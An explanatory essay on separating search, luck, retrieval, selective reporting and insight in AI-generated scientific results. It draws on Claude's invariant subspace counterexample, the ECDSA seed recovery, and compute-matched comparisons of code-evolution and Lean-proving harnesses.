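# Telling search, luck and insight apart in scientific results produced by AI

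## Why a correct result does not show how it was found

AI systems now produce new results in mathematics and other sciences. Most of these systems are large language models, which are programs trained on text that can reason at length in writing, run code and consult documents. People can often settle whether a result is right while learning very little about how the system found it. A mathematics paper from December 2026 is a clear example.

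On 2 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a five-page paper on the invariant subspace problem, with its model Claude as the only author. The problem concerns linear operators, which generalise matrices to spaces of infinitely many dimensions. In a finite-dimensional complex space, every linear transformation has an eigenvector and maps the line through that vector into itself, so the line is called an invariant subspace. Since the 1930s mathematicians had asked whether every bounded operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space must map some closed subspace into itself, apart from zero and the whole space. The standard example of such a space is ℓ², which consists of the infinite sequences of complex numbers whose squared absolute values have a finite sum.

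*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a post on the Spanish blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, recounts earlier results that did not settle the invariant subspace problem. Per Enflo and Charles Read found counterexamples in the 1980s, but only in the wider class of Banach spaces. In 2013 Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced that the answer for Hilbert spaces was yes, but a gap was found within days and they withdrew the paper. Enflo posted another positive answer in 2023, which other mathematicians never validated. Claude's answer is no, and the paper presenting it constructs a bounded operator on ℓ² whose only closed invariant subspaces are zero and ℓ² itself.

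This time the correctness is not in doubt. Anthropic also published the proof in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. No program can check that the Lean statement is the question mathematicians had in mind, and Anthropic's own files list small differences between the Lean version and the paper, including a factor of two in one estimate. Outsiders have examined this point. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes a rebuild of the Lean code from source that passed three separate proof checkers, and confirms that the formal statement concerns closed subspaces of a Hilbert space. Terence Tao, a Fields Medalist, spent more than an hour on video reading the written proof line by line. *Le « Mozart des maths » a tenté une expérience* (Lausson, 2026) reports that he accepted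 the proof but remained wary of computer checking.

Much less is public about how the proof was found. According to the paper's closing note, an internal research version of Claude obtained the proof on 14 November. Anthropic's researchers then read and confirmed the argument and worked with Claude on the writing. The paper also credits OpenAI, which in October had constructed an operator without hyperinvariant subspaces, meaning subspaces that every operator commuting with the given one maps into themselves. Claude read that construction on 5 November, while working on its own proof. Both constructions assemble the operator from finite-dimensional blocks. OpenAI kept the blocks apart with projections that commute with the operator. The range of any such projection is an invariant subspace, so the October operator could not settle the older question. Claude instead coupled copies of one block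 through small perturbations.

Anthropic did not name the model (Antipov, 2026, *5 страниц против столетия исследований*), and accounts of the paper do not give the number of attempts, the computing cost or the prompts. At least nine days passed between the reading of OpenAI's construction and the finished proof, and anywhere from one session to several thousand may have run in that time. It is also unclear from the accounts whether a mathematician gave Claude the OpenAI construction or Claude found it unaided.

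Reading a proof does not show whether it came from one good idea or from thousands of discarded drafts. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), Tao observes that proofs written by people tend to keep traces of where the author struggled, such as "an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma", and that heavy polishing by AI can remove them. Human authors can also describe their false starts, whereas current AI tools are, in his words, "quite opaque about their own problem-solving process", especially the proprietary ones.

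### Attempts, budgets, verifiers and harnesses

Four terms help describe how a result was found. An *attempt* is one run of an AI system on one problem, from a fresh start to an answer or to the end of its budget. The *budget* is the money, time, evaluations or tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) that an attempt or a whole project may use. The *verifier* is whatever decides whether a candidate counts as a success, which may be a proof checker, a program, an experiment or an expert. The *harness*, which some papers call a scaffold, is the code around a model that gives it tools, feedback and a loop to work in. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) summarizes the relation as "agent = model + harness".

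*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, discloses all four of these things. The benchmark has 68 open problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model makes one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. The harness supplies a command line, a text editor, mathematical software, a way to delegate work to subagents and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers, but no network access. The verifier, a program called Comparator, compiles each submission in isolation and accepts it only if it proves the identical Lean statement from the permitted axioms. The best of five models scored 3%, and readers know the conditions that produced that score, whereas for the invariant subspace paper they know the verifier and little else.

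### Five explanations

**Search** means generating many candidates and keeping those that the verifier accepts or scores highest. The *search space* is the set of candidates that the problem's formulation allows the system to propose. Liu says that in systems such as AlphaEvolve, a model proposes constructions and a program scores them, which works best when the objective is a number that a computer can calculate. A trained model proposes far better candidates than blind enumeration would, and Liu concedes that the line between clever search and genuine intelligence is debatable.

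An attempt succeeds by **luck** when most attempts under the same conditions would have failed. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed in one run and fail in another. The *random seed* is the number that fixes those random choices.

**Selective reporting** is the publishing of successes or favourable analyses without the failures that accompanied them. It explains why a result reached the public, not how it was found. It leaves out the *denominator*, the full number of problems, attempts or analyses from which the reported successes came. In October 2026, OpenAI released results on 372 problems and disclosed that its model had tried about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved. Because the total is known, readers can calculate a success rate of about 9% if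 partial solutions count and about 6% if they don't.

**Retrieval** means that the system got the answer, or a decisive part of it, from training data, search tools, prompts or files. Researchers call this *contamination* when it happens unnoticed or undisclosed. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum. At one extreme, the model reproduces an already published solution. Further along, it recombines known techniques, which can be legitimate research. Experts may need time to judge where a given proof lies on this spectrum.

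Here, **insight** means finding an idea that transfers, rather than only an answer that passes its check. An idea *transfers* if it makes other problems easier to solve or predict. Mathematicians and philosophers dispute what else the word should include, but this definition covers only the part we can test.

Claude's operator could involve all five. The block construction is retrieval, since it came from OpenAI's work, which is openly credited. The coupling of the blocks looks like the new idea, and it is an insight if it proves useful elsewhere. Claude may have tried a great many couplings before one worked, and the session that succeeded may have been a lucky one among many. Anthropic may also have tried the same model on twenty other famous problems that month and got nothing worth publishing. Evidence for one of these possibilities does not count against the rest, so it is usually better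 to ask how much each contributed than whether the result came from search or insight.

### What would have happened otherwise

Each explanation can be tested because it implies something about what would have happened under different conditions. The scheme below is provisional and was made for this purpose; it is not an established taxonomy.

| What one changes | What one looks for | What it would indicate |
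|---|---|---|
| The random seed, with budget and information held fixed | Most new attempts fail | Luck |
| The amount of compute | Success fades as the number of candidates falls | Search |
| The information available, including hints from people | Success disappears when a source or hint is missing | Retrieval, or human guidance |
| The reporting rule, so that every attempt becomes public | The result stands, but among many failures | Selective reporting |
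| The problem, with the new idea supplied | Other problems become easier | Insight |

Luck and search can overlap. If a company runs a thousand attempts that each have a small chance of success, any single success is lucky, but the project as a whole is a dependable search. Reducing compute can also hurt a system that hardly searches, because a long chain of reasoning may need many tokens even when it never backtracks. A fair test of search therefore has to vary the number of candidates as well as the total compute.

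For the invariant subspace proof, only Anthropic can make the first three changes, since nobody else has the model. The company could, for instance, run the same model repeatedly from a fresh start, without OpenAI's October construction, and count how often it reaches a proof. But any mathematician can test transfer, since the proof is public, by trying the coupled blocks on another question about operators.

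Occasionally, something close to a rerun happens without anyone planning it. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. According to Liu, Anthropic reported days later that its model Claude Mythos had independently found a slightly weaker disproof. A second system's success is evidence against luck, but weaker evidence if the people running that system already knew the conjecture was false, because then nobody needs to spend effort trying to prove it.

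### Five weaknesses in the public evidence

Most published cases lack the information these comparisons require. Tao complained in his August essay, developed from a lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, that most evidence on the mathematical abilities of AI has "not been gathered under controlled scientific conditions". Adamczewski and Bloom use his remarks to identify four weaknesses in this evidence and add one of their own.

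*Reporting bias* comes first on their list: companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures, which leaves "a numerator without a denominator".

*Undisclosed effort* is the second weakness. If the number of attempts and the compute are secret, readers can't tell a discovery that took little effort from one that took an enormous search. Some companies occasionally disclose more. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a member of staff asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where the zeros of a certain function lie. Claude failed, but along the way it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. Anthropic put the effort at two sessions and 31 million output tokens. The token count limits how much searching those sessions can have contained.

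The third weakness, *human guidance*, applies to all five explanations. A user who knows mathematics well can steer a model with a well-chosen hint, so a result may reflect real insight that came from the user. Prompts would help to settle this, but companies seldom publish them. According to Leech and colleagues, only ten of OpenAI's 372 results in October came with the prompts, and only those ten came with a summary of what the model had tried.

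The fourth is *contamination*. It is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature, and contamination is hardest to rule out when nobody outside the company can inspect the model's training data.

Adamczewski and Bloom also point to the lack of systematic comparison between models. When a company announces that its newest system has solved a problem, nobody knows whether last year's system would have solved it with the same budget, or whether a competitor's would have done so more cheaply. An apparent leap in ability may only mean that nobody had given the problem to a model before.

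A benchmark that fixes the problems, budgets and harness avoids four of these defects. Fixing these conditions does not prevent contamination, so Adamczewski and Bloom chose problems with no known solution. That choice guarantees only that the complete answer is new. They warn that famous open problems "may fall to a small tweak of existing methods" that everyone had missed.

### Why it matters when the result is true

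A mathematician who wants to use the theorem can reasonably ignore how Claude found the operator, because the operator exists either way. But how Claude found it matters to anyone who wants to predict what the system will do next.

Suppose one system solves a certain kind of problem in 95 out of 100 attempts, and another in 1 out of 100. The first system's owner makes one attempt, while the second's makes 300 and publishes the best. If the attempts are independent, the second owner's chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The two owners are therefore about equally likely to have a proof to publish, and their proofs may be identical. But if each system gets only one attempt at the next problem of the same kind, the first has a 95% chance of solving it and the second has a 1% chance.

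The other explanations also change the forecast. If a result came from a large search, similar results should follow in fields where many candidates can be generated and checked quickly by computer, and should be rarer where each check takes a month in a laboratory. If the system relied on retrieval, it should do worse on questions with little published research. If successes were reported selectively, the true success rate is lower than the announcements suggest. Insight supports the most optimistic forecast, because a transferable idea should help solve related problems, even for people and weaker models that have only read the paper.

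A forecast about what a technique can prove is different from a forecast about what the system that used it can prove. In August Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the techniques behind the 67.2% bound to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced a proof that he had found with Claude. According to Liu, he released it in Lean with a short explanatory note. Anthropic's August forecast covered only the techniques behind the bound, not what Claude might do with others.

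## Search and comparison at equal compute

A blind search picks candidates by a rule, such as counting upwards or choosing at random, that ignores what makes a candidate good. A guided search takes candidates from a source that favours promising ones, which in AI research is now usually a language model. Judging how much a system contributed to a discovery requires separating the quality of its proposals from their number.

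### What selection can contribute

The number of proposals can explain only a limited amount. Suppose a system generates N candidates and the verifier picks one. Identifying one item among N takes log₂ N yes-or-no answers, or *bits*, so the pick adds at most log₂ N bits to what the candidates already contained. That is about 20 bits for a million candidates and 30 for a billion, since each doubling of N adds only one bit.

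If blind guessing in a very broad space would find an acceptable answer once in 2¹⁰⁰ tries, finding one takes 100 bits. If a model finds an answer once in a million samples, selection accounts for about 20 of those bits. The other 80 came from the model's proposals or from the people who formulated the problem. If those people had narrowed the space until one candidate in 2⁶⁰ was acceptable, they supplied 40 bits and the model supplied 40. If blind guessing within the formulation succeeds with probability *p* and the model succeeds with probability *q*, the model's share is log₂(*q*/*p*) bits and selection's share is about log₂(1/*q*). Nobody knows *p* for an open research problem, so this is more a way of thinking than a measurement. Still, it shows why trying a million things rarely fully explains how a model found a long proof.

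The limit applies to a choice made after all the candidates have been generated. A search that uses earlier scores to shape later candidates can gain more information from its verifier. Twenty yes-or-no answers that each halve the remaining possibilities provide 20 bits, enough to single out one item in a million, whereas picking the best of twenty finished candidates provides only 4.3 bits. Many AI discovery systems feed scores back to the model for this reason, but only experiments can show how much they gain.

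### The origin of the ECDSA seeds

An episode from October 2026 included both a blind search and a guided one. ECDSA, a widely used method for digital signatures, relies on elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2000. Each curve has a published 160-bit number, called a seed, which a hash function scrambles to produce one of the curve's coefficients. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency supplied the seeds without explaining them. Some people suspected that the agency had tried many seeds until one gave a curve it could break. In the best-known story, which was more innocent, an NSA employee named Jerry Solinas had hashed a joke about himself and a colleague deserving a raise.

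That story determined where people looked. When the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda offered a bounty for the answer in 2023, searchers hashed English sentences combined with counters. Owen (2026), in *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means*, reports that Anthropic employees had also tried passphrases and found nothing. More computing power would not have helped, because the seeds were never hashed sentences, so the search space did not contain the answer.

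Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that an Anthropic employee then gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the passphrase theory. Claude solved it in under 30 minutes. In Owen's account, Claude guessed that the original software had used a random-number generator from a 1990s C library, and wrote a program that checked the seeds for traces of one. In some seeds, every 32-bit word began with a zero, which chance would produce about once in 5,810 cases. The pattern fits lrand48, a C function that returns only the top 31 bits of a 48-bit internal state. Claude recovered the hidden states with LLL, a standard algorithm for this kind of problem, and ran the generator backwards to its starting values, which were clock times, in seconds, from May 1997 to April 1998.

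In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reproduced the result with his own code. The NSA's program started the generator from the clock, took 20 bytes at a time as a candidate seed, and rejected every seed that gave an invalid curve. The published seed for the curve P-256 was the 1,842nd candidate in its run. This was a blind search, since starting the generator from the clock does not make any particular curve more likely, and picking one of 1,842 candidates takes about 11 bits of information.

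Claude's search depended on its choice of what to try. Once the generator is known, a starting time and a position in the run determine each seed. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and the highest position among the prime-curve seeds in Valsorda's list is 7,026. This gives roughly 4.4 × 10¹¹ possibilities, or 39 bits, which a modern computer could enumerate in hours without any clever algorithm. A wrong hypothesis with this many possibilities would reproduce a given 160-bit seed by chance with a probability of about 2⁻¹²¹, so a match confirms the hypothesis. Trying a common C-library generator seems an ordinary idea in hindsight. Some of the credit may belong to the employee, whose prompt left out the story that had misled earlier searchers.

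Valsorda uses the same arithmetic to assess the suspicion of a backdoor. If the NSA could have picked any second in 1997 and 1998, it would have had about 26 bits of choice. He adds 4 bits for a choice among the first 16 usable candidates, because the program skipped some usable seeds for reasons nobody has explained. The total is 30 bits, whereas a technique that the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described for steering the choice towards a weak curve used 70 bits.

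### How code evolution works

Claude chose its own search space. In *code evolution*, a widely used method for AI-driven discovery, people usually choose the search space beforehand and a language model searches within it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known such system, and Sakana AI's ShinkaEvolve is an open-source counterpart designed to need fewer samples.

A standard test problem is to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *LabBook*, describe the evolutionary loop that most such systems share. Applied to the circles, it runs as follows:

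1. People write a description of the problem, a starting program and an evaluator. The evaluator reads 78 numbers, which are two coordinates and a radius for each circle, and computes the score if the packing is valid.
2. The harness stores every program it has evaluated, with its score, in an archive.
3. It selects one or a few programs from the archive as parents, usually favouring a mixture of high scores and variety.
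4. It puts the parents' code and scores into a prompt and asks the language model to improve or combine them.
5. It runs the new program, scores the output, adds both to the archive and goes back to the third step. When the budget is gone, it returns the best program.

The candidates here are programs, and a program can run its own search. Many call a numerical optimiser that adjusts the circles for minutes. If 1,000 programs each check a million packings, N is a billion instead of a thousand, and the limit on what selection can supply rises from 10 bits to 30. The optimiser may gain still more from feedback, because each score helps it choose the next adjustment.

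Yuan and colleagues point out that selecting parents also loses information, because a program that never becomes a parent disappears from later prompts even if its failure was instructive. Their alternative, LabBook, has no population. A single agent keeps notes on everything it has tried and can reopen any earlier record. On 49 computer-science problems, using the model DeepSeek V4 Flash, LabBook passed the final average score of AdaEvolve, an evolutionary system, after spending $0.24 per problem, compared with AdaEvolve's $0.35.

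### Building a compute-matched baseline

When an evolutionary system finds a new bound, its designers tend to credit the evolutionary search. Testing that claim requires a *compute-matched baseline*, a simpler method given the same compute budget, model and information. If the baseline does equally well, the evolutionary search added no benefit that the test could detect.

A comparison of two methods has to use the same model, prompt, search space, verifier and budget for both. If the models differ, the comparison mixes the quality of the model with the quality of the method. A different prompt can give one method hints that the other lacks, and a different search space may put the best answer out of one method's reach. The verifier must apply the same rules and tolerances to both methods, and the budget must include failed attempts.

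Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, built two simple baselines. The first, *independent sampling*, sends the same prompt to the model repeatedly and keeps the best program. The second, *sequential sampling*, works in generations of 20 programs. After the first generation, each prompt also includes three programs from the previous generation with their scores, drawn at random from those that ran without errors. The process restarts after ten generations. Neither baseline favours high-scoring programs as parents, so both lack evolutionary selection. ShinkaEvolve has tens of method-specific settings, sequential sampling has three and independent sampling has none.

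### Nine mathematical bounds at $20 each

Gideoni and colleagues compared these methods on nine problems from the original AlphaEvolve work, with a budget of $20 for each method on each problem. All methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ends in January 2025, months before AlphaEvolve's results appeared. On some problems the aim is to reduce an upper bound, so a lower number is better.

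| Problem | Better | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling | AlphaEvolve (budget unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation inequality | lower | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 | 1.505 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 | 0.8962 |
| Uncertainty inequality | lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap | lower | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 | 0.3809 |
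| Sums and differences of sets | higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Ratio of largest to smallest distance, 16 points | lower | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88926 |
| Heilbronn triangles | higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |
| Circle packing | higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Each count includes two ties, so independent sampling won two and lost five, while sequential sampling won four and lost three. The scores show that sampling without evolution can achieve most of ShinkaEvolve's performance, though not that evolution is useless. They also show that giving the model some of its earlier programs helps, even when nobody selects the best ones.

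ShinkaEvolve beat both baselines by a substantial margin on the second autocorrelation inequality, and by tiny margins on Erdős's minimum overlap problem and on circle packing.

The kissing number is the largest number of equal spheres that can all touch one central sphere. In 11 dimensions, mathematicians already knew an arrangement of 592, and AlphaEvolve found one of 593. Both baselines reached 438, beating ShinkaEvolve's 402, but every $20 method fell more than 150 spheres short of the earlier 592. Gideoni and colleagues observe that models tend to write out a new arrangement from scratch, at least at first, when it is better to extend a known one. AlphaEvolve probably had a far larger budget and certainly had more expert knowledge in its setup. Nobody outside Google can say whether the budget, the expert knowledge or the evolutionary machinery closed the gap.

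The comparison has other weak points. ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, because running all three methods cost more than $70 each time, and one lucky or unlucky run could change a row of the table. The baselines used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, whereas ShinkaEvolve mixed it with two cheaper models from the same family. However, Gideoni and colleagues tuned ShinkaEvolve after finding that its default settings could not compete, and Robert Lange, ShinkaEvolve's lead author, helped with the runs.

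### Prompts and formulations

ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing contains a good deal of expert knowledge. It gives the best known score, suggests larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges, and recommends particular optimisation routines. With this prompt, ShinkaEvolve found the best packing in three runs out of three. When Gideoni and colleagues replaced it with one that described little more than the task, ShinkaEvolve found that packing in one run out of three.

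Six runs are too few to measure the effect. If the prompts made no difference and four of the six runs succeeded anyway, there would be a one-in-five chance that all three expert-prompt runs were among the successes. But another test also suggests that prompts matter. The two baselines did worse with ShinkaEvolve's expert prompt than with the minimal one. Independent sampling fell from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.636 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's designers wrote the hints to prevent errors their system tends to make. A different hint did help independent sampling. In an earlier version of the study, the prompt included an exact routine for computing the largest possible radii, and 1,000 samples were then enough to match ShinkaEvolve's packing.

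Using the same prompt for both methods is therefore necessary but may not be sufficient. If someone has spent weeks fitting the prompt to one method, the other is run with advice written to correct the first method's mistakes. A minimal prompt avoids this, as does giving the designers of each method equal time to write their own prompt.

The formulation had a larger effect than the search method. The uncertainty inequality concerns a function and its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a combination of waves. Each of the two has a distance from the origin beyond which it is never negative, and mathematicians want to know how small the product of these distances can be. In 2017 Felipe Gonçalves and colleagues looked for functions that make it small by adjusting four coefficients of a series, and reached 0.3523. AlphaEvolve searched the same family of functions and lowered the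 bound to 0.3521, as did every method in the $20 comparison.

Gideoni and colleagues then allowed eight coefficients instead of four, and rescaled the polynomials in the series to avoid large rounding errors in the higher terms. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines now reached 0.3482 for the same $20. Reformulating the problem improved the result about twenty times as much as searching the old space had.

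Shrinking the search space had the opposite effect. When Gideoni and colleagues capped the radius of each circle at 0.1, although good packings contain circles with radii of about 0.13, all three methods stopped at a score of 2.514. Restricting the Erdős overlap problem to step functions with ten steps left all three at 0.3824, against a best known value of 0.3809. In both cases the formulation limited the result, and simple searches reached that limit as well as complicated ones did.

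By the earlier arithmetic, much of the information in such a result comes from whoever chose the search space. For AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, a person chose it. A report that an AI system improved a bound is hard to interpret unless it also describes the formulation and identifies who devised it.

### Dollars, tokens, evaluations and hours

"The same budget" can mean several things, and a method may look efficient in one unit and wasteful in another.

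Evaluations, or iterations of the loop, are the easiest to count. They are the right unit when each check is the expensive part, as in a laboratory. But an iteration may involve one model call in one harness and several in another. Yuan and colleagues gave every method 50 iterations in their circle-packing runs with Qwen 3.6 Flash, yet the cost ranged from $0.30 for the evolutionary system EvoX to $0.82 for their own method, LabBook. AdaEvolve got a better score than LabBook for $0.40.

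Tokens measure the model's work more directly, but two systems that use the same number of tokens can have very different bills. Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) note in *h1* that output tokens can cost up to 100 times as much as cached input, which is text the provider has already processed and stored.

Yuan and colleagues therefore compare systems by dollar cost, as do Moalla and colleagues. A price puts all kinds of tokens on one scale and lets people combine cheap and expensive models. But prices include profit margins and change over time, so an old comparison may not hold at today's rates. Internal models like the one behind the ECDSA result have no public price. A model's bill also leaves out the cost of running the candidate programs.

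Comparing methods by wall-clock time favours those that can run in parallel. The baselines of Gideoni and colleagues took one to three hours per mathematical problem, while ShinkaEvolve took about ten. The baselines were faster because the programs within a batch don't depend on one another.

A comparison at equal compute is more convincing if its result holds when compute is measured in different units. For the nine bounds, Gideoni and colleagues repeated the comparison with the number of evaluated programs as the budget, and the baselines' chance of matching ShinkaEvolve fell only slightly. In a separate test, each method could write 50 programs for each of ten difficult optimisation problems, and both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. A third test gave every method 24 hours and one graphics processor for each of ten machine-learning competitions. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system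 built for such competitions, in six of them, but independent sampling beat it in only two. Elaborate selection wasn't necessary in these competitions, but feedback about errors was, because first drafts almost never ran without errors. Gideoni and colleagues therefore had to add a debugging step to both baselines.

### Why two pass@1 scores may not be comparable

Papers on automated proof often report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The amount of work behind pass@1, the figure for a single attempt, varies because each team decides what one attempt includes. Moalla and colleagues give examples of what counts as one attempt in systems that write proofs in Lean. Goedel-Architect may revise its plan for the proof up to 16 times, and AxProverBase allows 50 rounds of work. Among the successful attempts in Moalla and colleagues' own study, which also count as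 pass@1, the longest ran for 95 hours, and one went through 1,123 rounds.

During one long attempt, a model can abandon an approach and try another, which is much the same as making a second attempt. Moalla and colleagues therefore treat pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, as a curve that rises with the compute budget. Two systems can be compared only at the same budget.

The h1 system, developed at Meta, is a deliberately simple harness for Lean. The model edits a proof file and sees the compiler's errors after every edit. It can search the library of known theorems and test fragments of a proof. When it submits the file or runs out of turns, an external program checks the proof against the original statement. If the proof is rejected, a language model summarises the progress and lessons so far, and the next round begins from the same file. The loop ends when a proof is accepted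 or the budget runs out. Several specialised systems split the theorem into lemmas and assign the parts to separate agents, but nothing in h1's code tells the model to do either.

With the same models, h1 usually equalled those systems at lower cost, although not always:

| Problems and model | Specialised system | h1 |
|---|---|---|
| 672 university competition problems, DeepSeek V4 Flash | Goedel-Architect, best of four runs: 597 solved, $1.47 per problem | One run: 598 solved, $1.08 per problem |
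| Five open Erdős problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro | AlphaProof Nexus: 76% success, $317 per success | 82.5% success, $121 per success |
| 23 theorems at doctoral level, Claude Opus 4.7 | MerLean: 10 solved, $118 per solution | 9 solved, $44 per solution |
| Erdős problem 125, Gemini 3.1 Pro | AlphaProof Nexus: solved | 0 of 16 attempts |

The Erdős figures in the second row cover only the five problems that h1 and both versions of AlphaProof Nexus, basic and full, had each solved at least once. AlphaProof Nexus is a Google DeepMind system that develops many proof sketches in parallel. This rule excludes problem 125, where every h1 attempt timed out. The cost per success also leaves out groups of attempts that never produced a proof. When Moalla and colleagues included all failures, h1's cost rose from $121 to $138. A longer single attempt was still cheaper than repetition, since three shorter h1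 attempts cost $202 to reach the same success rate. At larger budgets, repetition reached higher success rates.

The study also compares h1 with Numina, a system built on Claude Opus 4.5, on one problem from the 2025 Putnam competition. Numina needed a special workflow with a $1,000 budget and a hint from GPT-5.2, while GPT-5.2 alone solved the problem in h1 for $81.52. This comparison is less closely matched because the $1,000 is a budget rather than the amount spent, and the main models differ. In a closer test, both systems used Opus 4.5 on all twelve problems of the competition. h1 solved seven, and Numina, without its extra models for informal proofs, solved four.

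Moalla and colleagues also show how a poor baseline can make a complicated system look necessary. Goedel-Architect's designers had compared it with a simple tool-using loop, which solved 54.5% of a 200-problem sample with 32 attempts per problem. With the same model, h1, which is also a simple loop, solved 89% of the full set with one attempt per problem. The difference must therefore come from how well each loop suits the model.

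AxProverBase, another simple loop, shows some of the reasons. With Gemini 3 Flash and $20 per problem, it solved 18 of 100 competition problems, while h1 solved 69. AxProverBase regenerates the whole proof after each round of feedback, whereas h1 makes small edits. Invalid library imports accounted for 42% of AxProverBase's failed compilations, and h1 prevents this error by importing the whole library in advance. A system can look better than it is when compared with a baseline that has such defects. The model's settings also matter. With low reasoning effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro in h1 solved 89 of these 100 problems at $20.63 each, and with high effort it solved 99 at $5.34 each.

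### Testing the model instead of the pipeline

Independent sampling draws on what a language model has learned from much of the mathematical literature, so its success doesn't show that a discovery needed only brute force. Comparing it with ShinkaEvolve holds the model roughly constant and changes the pipeline, meaning the archive, the selection of parents and everything else around the model. When independent sampling matches ShinkaEvolve, the result is evidence that the pipeline deserves less of the credit and that the model and the formulation of the problem deserve more.

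Testing the model's own contribution requires baselines that replace the model.

The simplest replacement for the language model is random search within the same formulation. For circle packing, a short program could repeatedly place 26 centres at random, calculate the best radii for them, and improve the arrangement with a standard optimiser. It should get as much processor time as the model-written programs used. Gideoni and colleagues let each program run for up to five minutes, so a thousand programs may use more than 80 hours. If random starts reached a sum of radii of about 2.636 in that time, the language model would have contributed little beyond recommending an optimiser. If they never came close, the model's proposals would deserve credit.

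*Bayesian optimisation* is a stronger control than random choice when each evaluation takes a lot of time or money. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and chooses the next experiment where the model predicts a good outcome or its prediction is very uncertain. A language model has to beat this method before its scientific knowledge can explain an advantage in choosing experiments. Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues (2026) study such choices in *LLM-AutoSciLab*, using simulations of enzyme reactions and gene networks. Their system generates several explanations of the data and runs the experiment for which the explanations' predictions differ most. They report that it needs between a fifth and a half as many experiments as the strongest competing methods. They distinguish it from Bayesian designs, which usually work within a class of models fixed in advance.

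LLM-AutoSciLab samples many hypotheses from a language model before each experiment, and a count of experiments leaves out the cost of that sampling. This cost may hardly matter in a real laboratory, but simulated experiments are nearly free, so the same money could pay for many more of them with a Bayesian method. A fair comparison would report both the number of experiments and the total cost.

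Running an *older model at equal cost* tests whether a discovery needed the newest system. The harness stays fixed and only the model changes. On the 23 doctoral-level theorems, h1 solved 9 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 13 with its direct successor, Opus 4.8, at a similar price per solution ($44 and $49). The gain more plausibly came from the better model than from any change in search, unless the newer model had seen relevant solutions in training. Repeating such tests in more than one harness is safer, because the choice of harness can reverse the ranking of two models. Gemini 3 Flash did worse than Claude Opus 4.5 in AxProverBase but better in h1 at the same budget.

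This last control would suit the ECDSA result. Anyone with access to an older public model could disconnect it from the internet, give it the published seeds and the half hour Claude needed, and leave out the passphrase story. A model trained before October 2026 cannot have seen Anthropic's explanation. If the older model also thought of a C-library generator in most runs, then the problem had probably just needed a fresh look since 2000, and Claude's success would be weak evidence of a new ability.

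## Luck and repeated attempts

Many comparisons between AI systems use a single run of each. For example, ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each of the nine mathematical bounds, and in FrontierMath Erdős each model makes one attempt per problem. A single run can go unusually well or badly, so predicting how a system will do next time requires knowing roughly how much its results vary.

### Two kinds of luck

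A result involves *sampling luck* if most other random seeds would not have reproduced it, and *epistemic luck* if faulty reasoning happened to lead to a correct conclusion. Interest in epistemic luck goes back to the philosopher Edmund Gettier, who in 1963 described people whose beliefs are true and justified but seem to fall short of knowledge because they are true only by coincidence. An example is someone who reads the right time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. In *Epistemic Luck* (2005), Duncan Pritchard proposed, roughly, that a belief is true by luck if the same way of forming it could easily have led to a false one.

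Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes, which gives the right answer, 1/4. If it does this in every run, new seeds will reproduce the answer, so there is no sampling luck. But the same method also turns 13/34 into 1/4, which is wrong, and it works for only four proper fractions of this shape: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. Suppose another model correctly divides the top and bottom by 16, but in only one run out of fifty, and gives a wrong answer in the rest. Its success involves sampling luck, although its method would work on any fraction. Changing the seed tests for sampling luck, while changing the problem or reading the reasoning tests for epistemic luck.

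A proof checker rules out epistemic luck in a finished proof because it accepts only steps that follow logically. Numerical answers and experimental results can be right even when the reasoning behind them is wrong. For example, a drug may work for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis that led a system to propose it.

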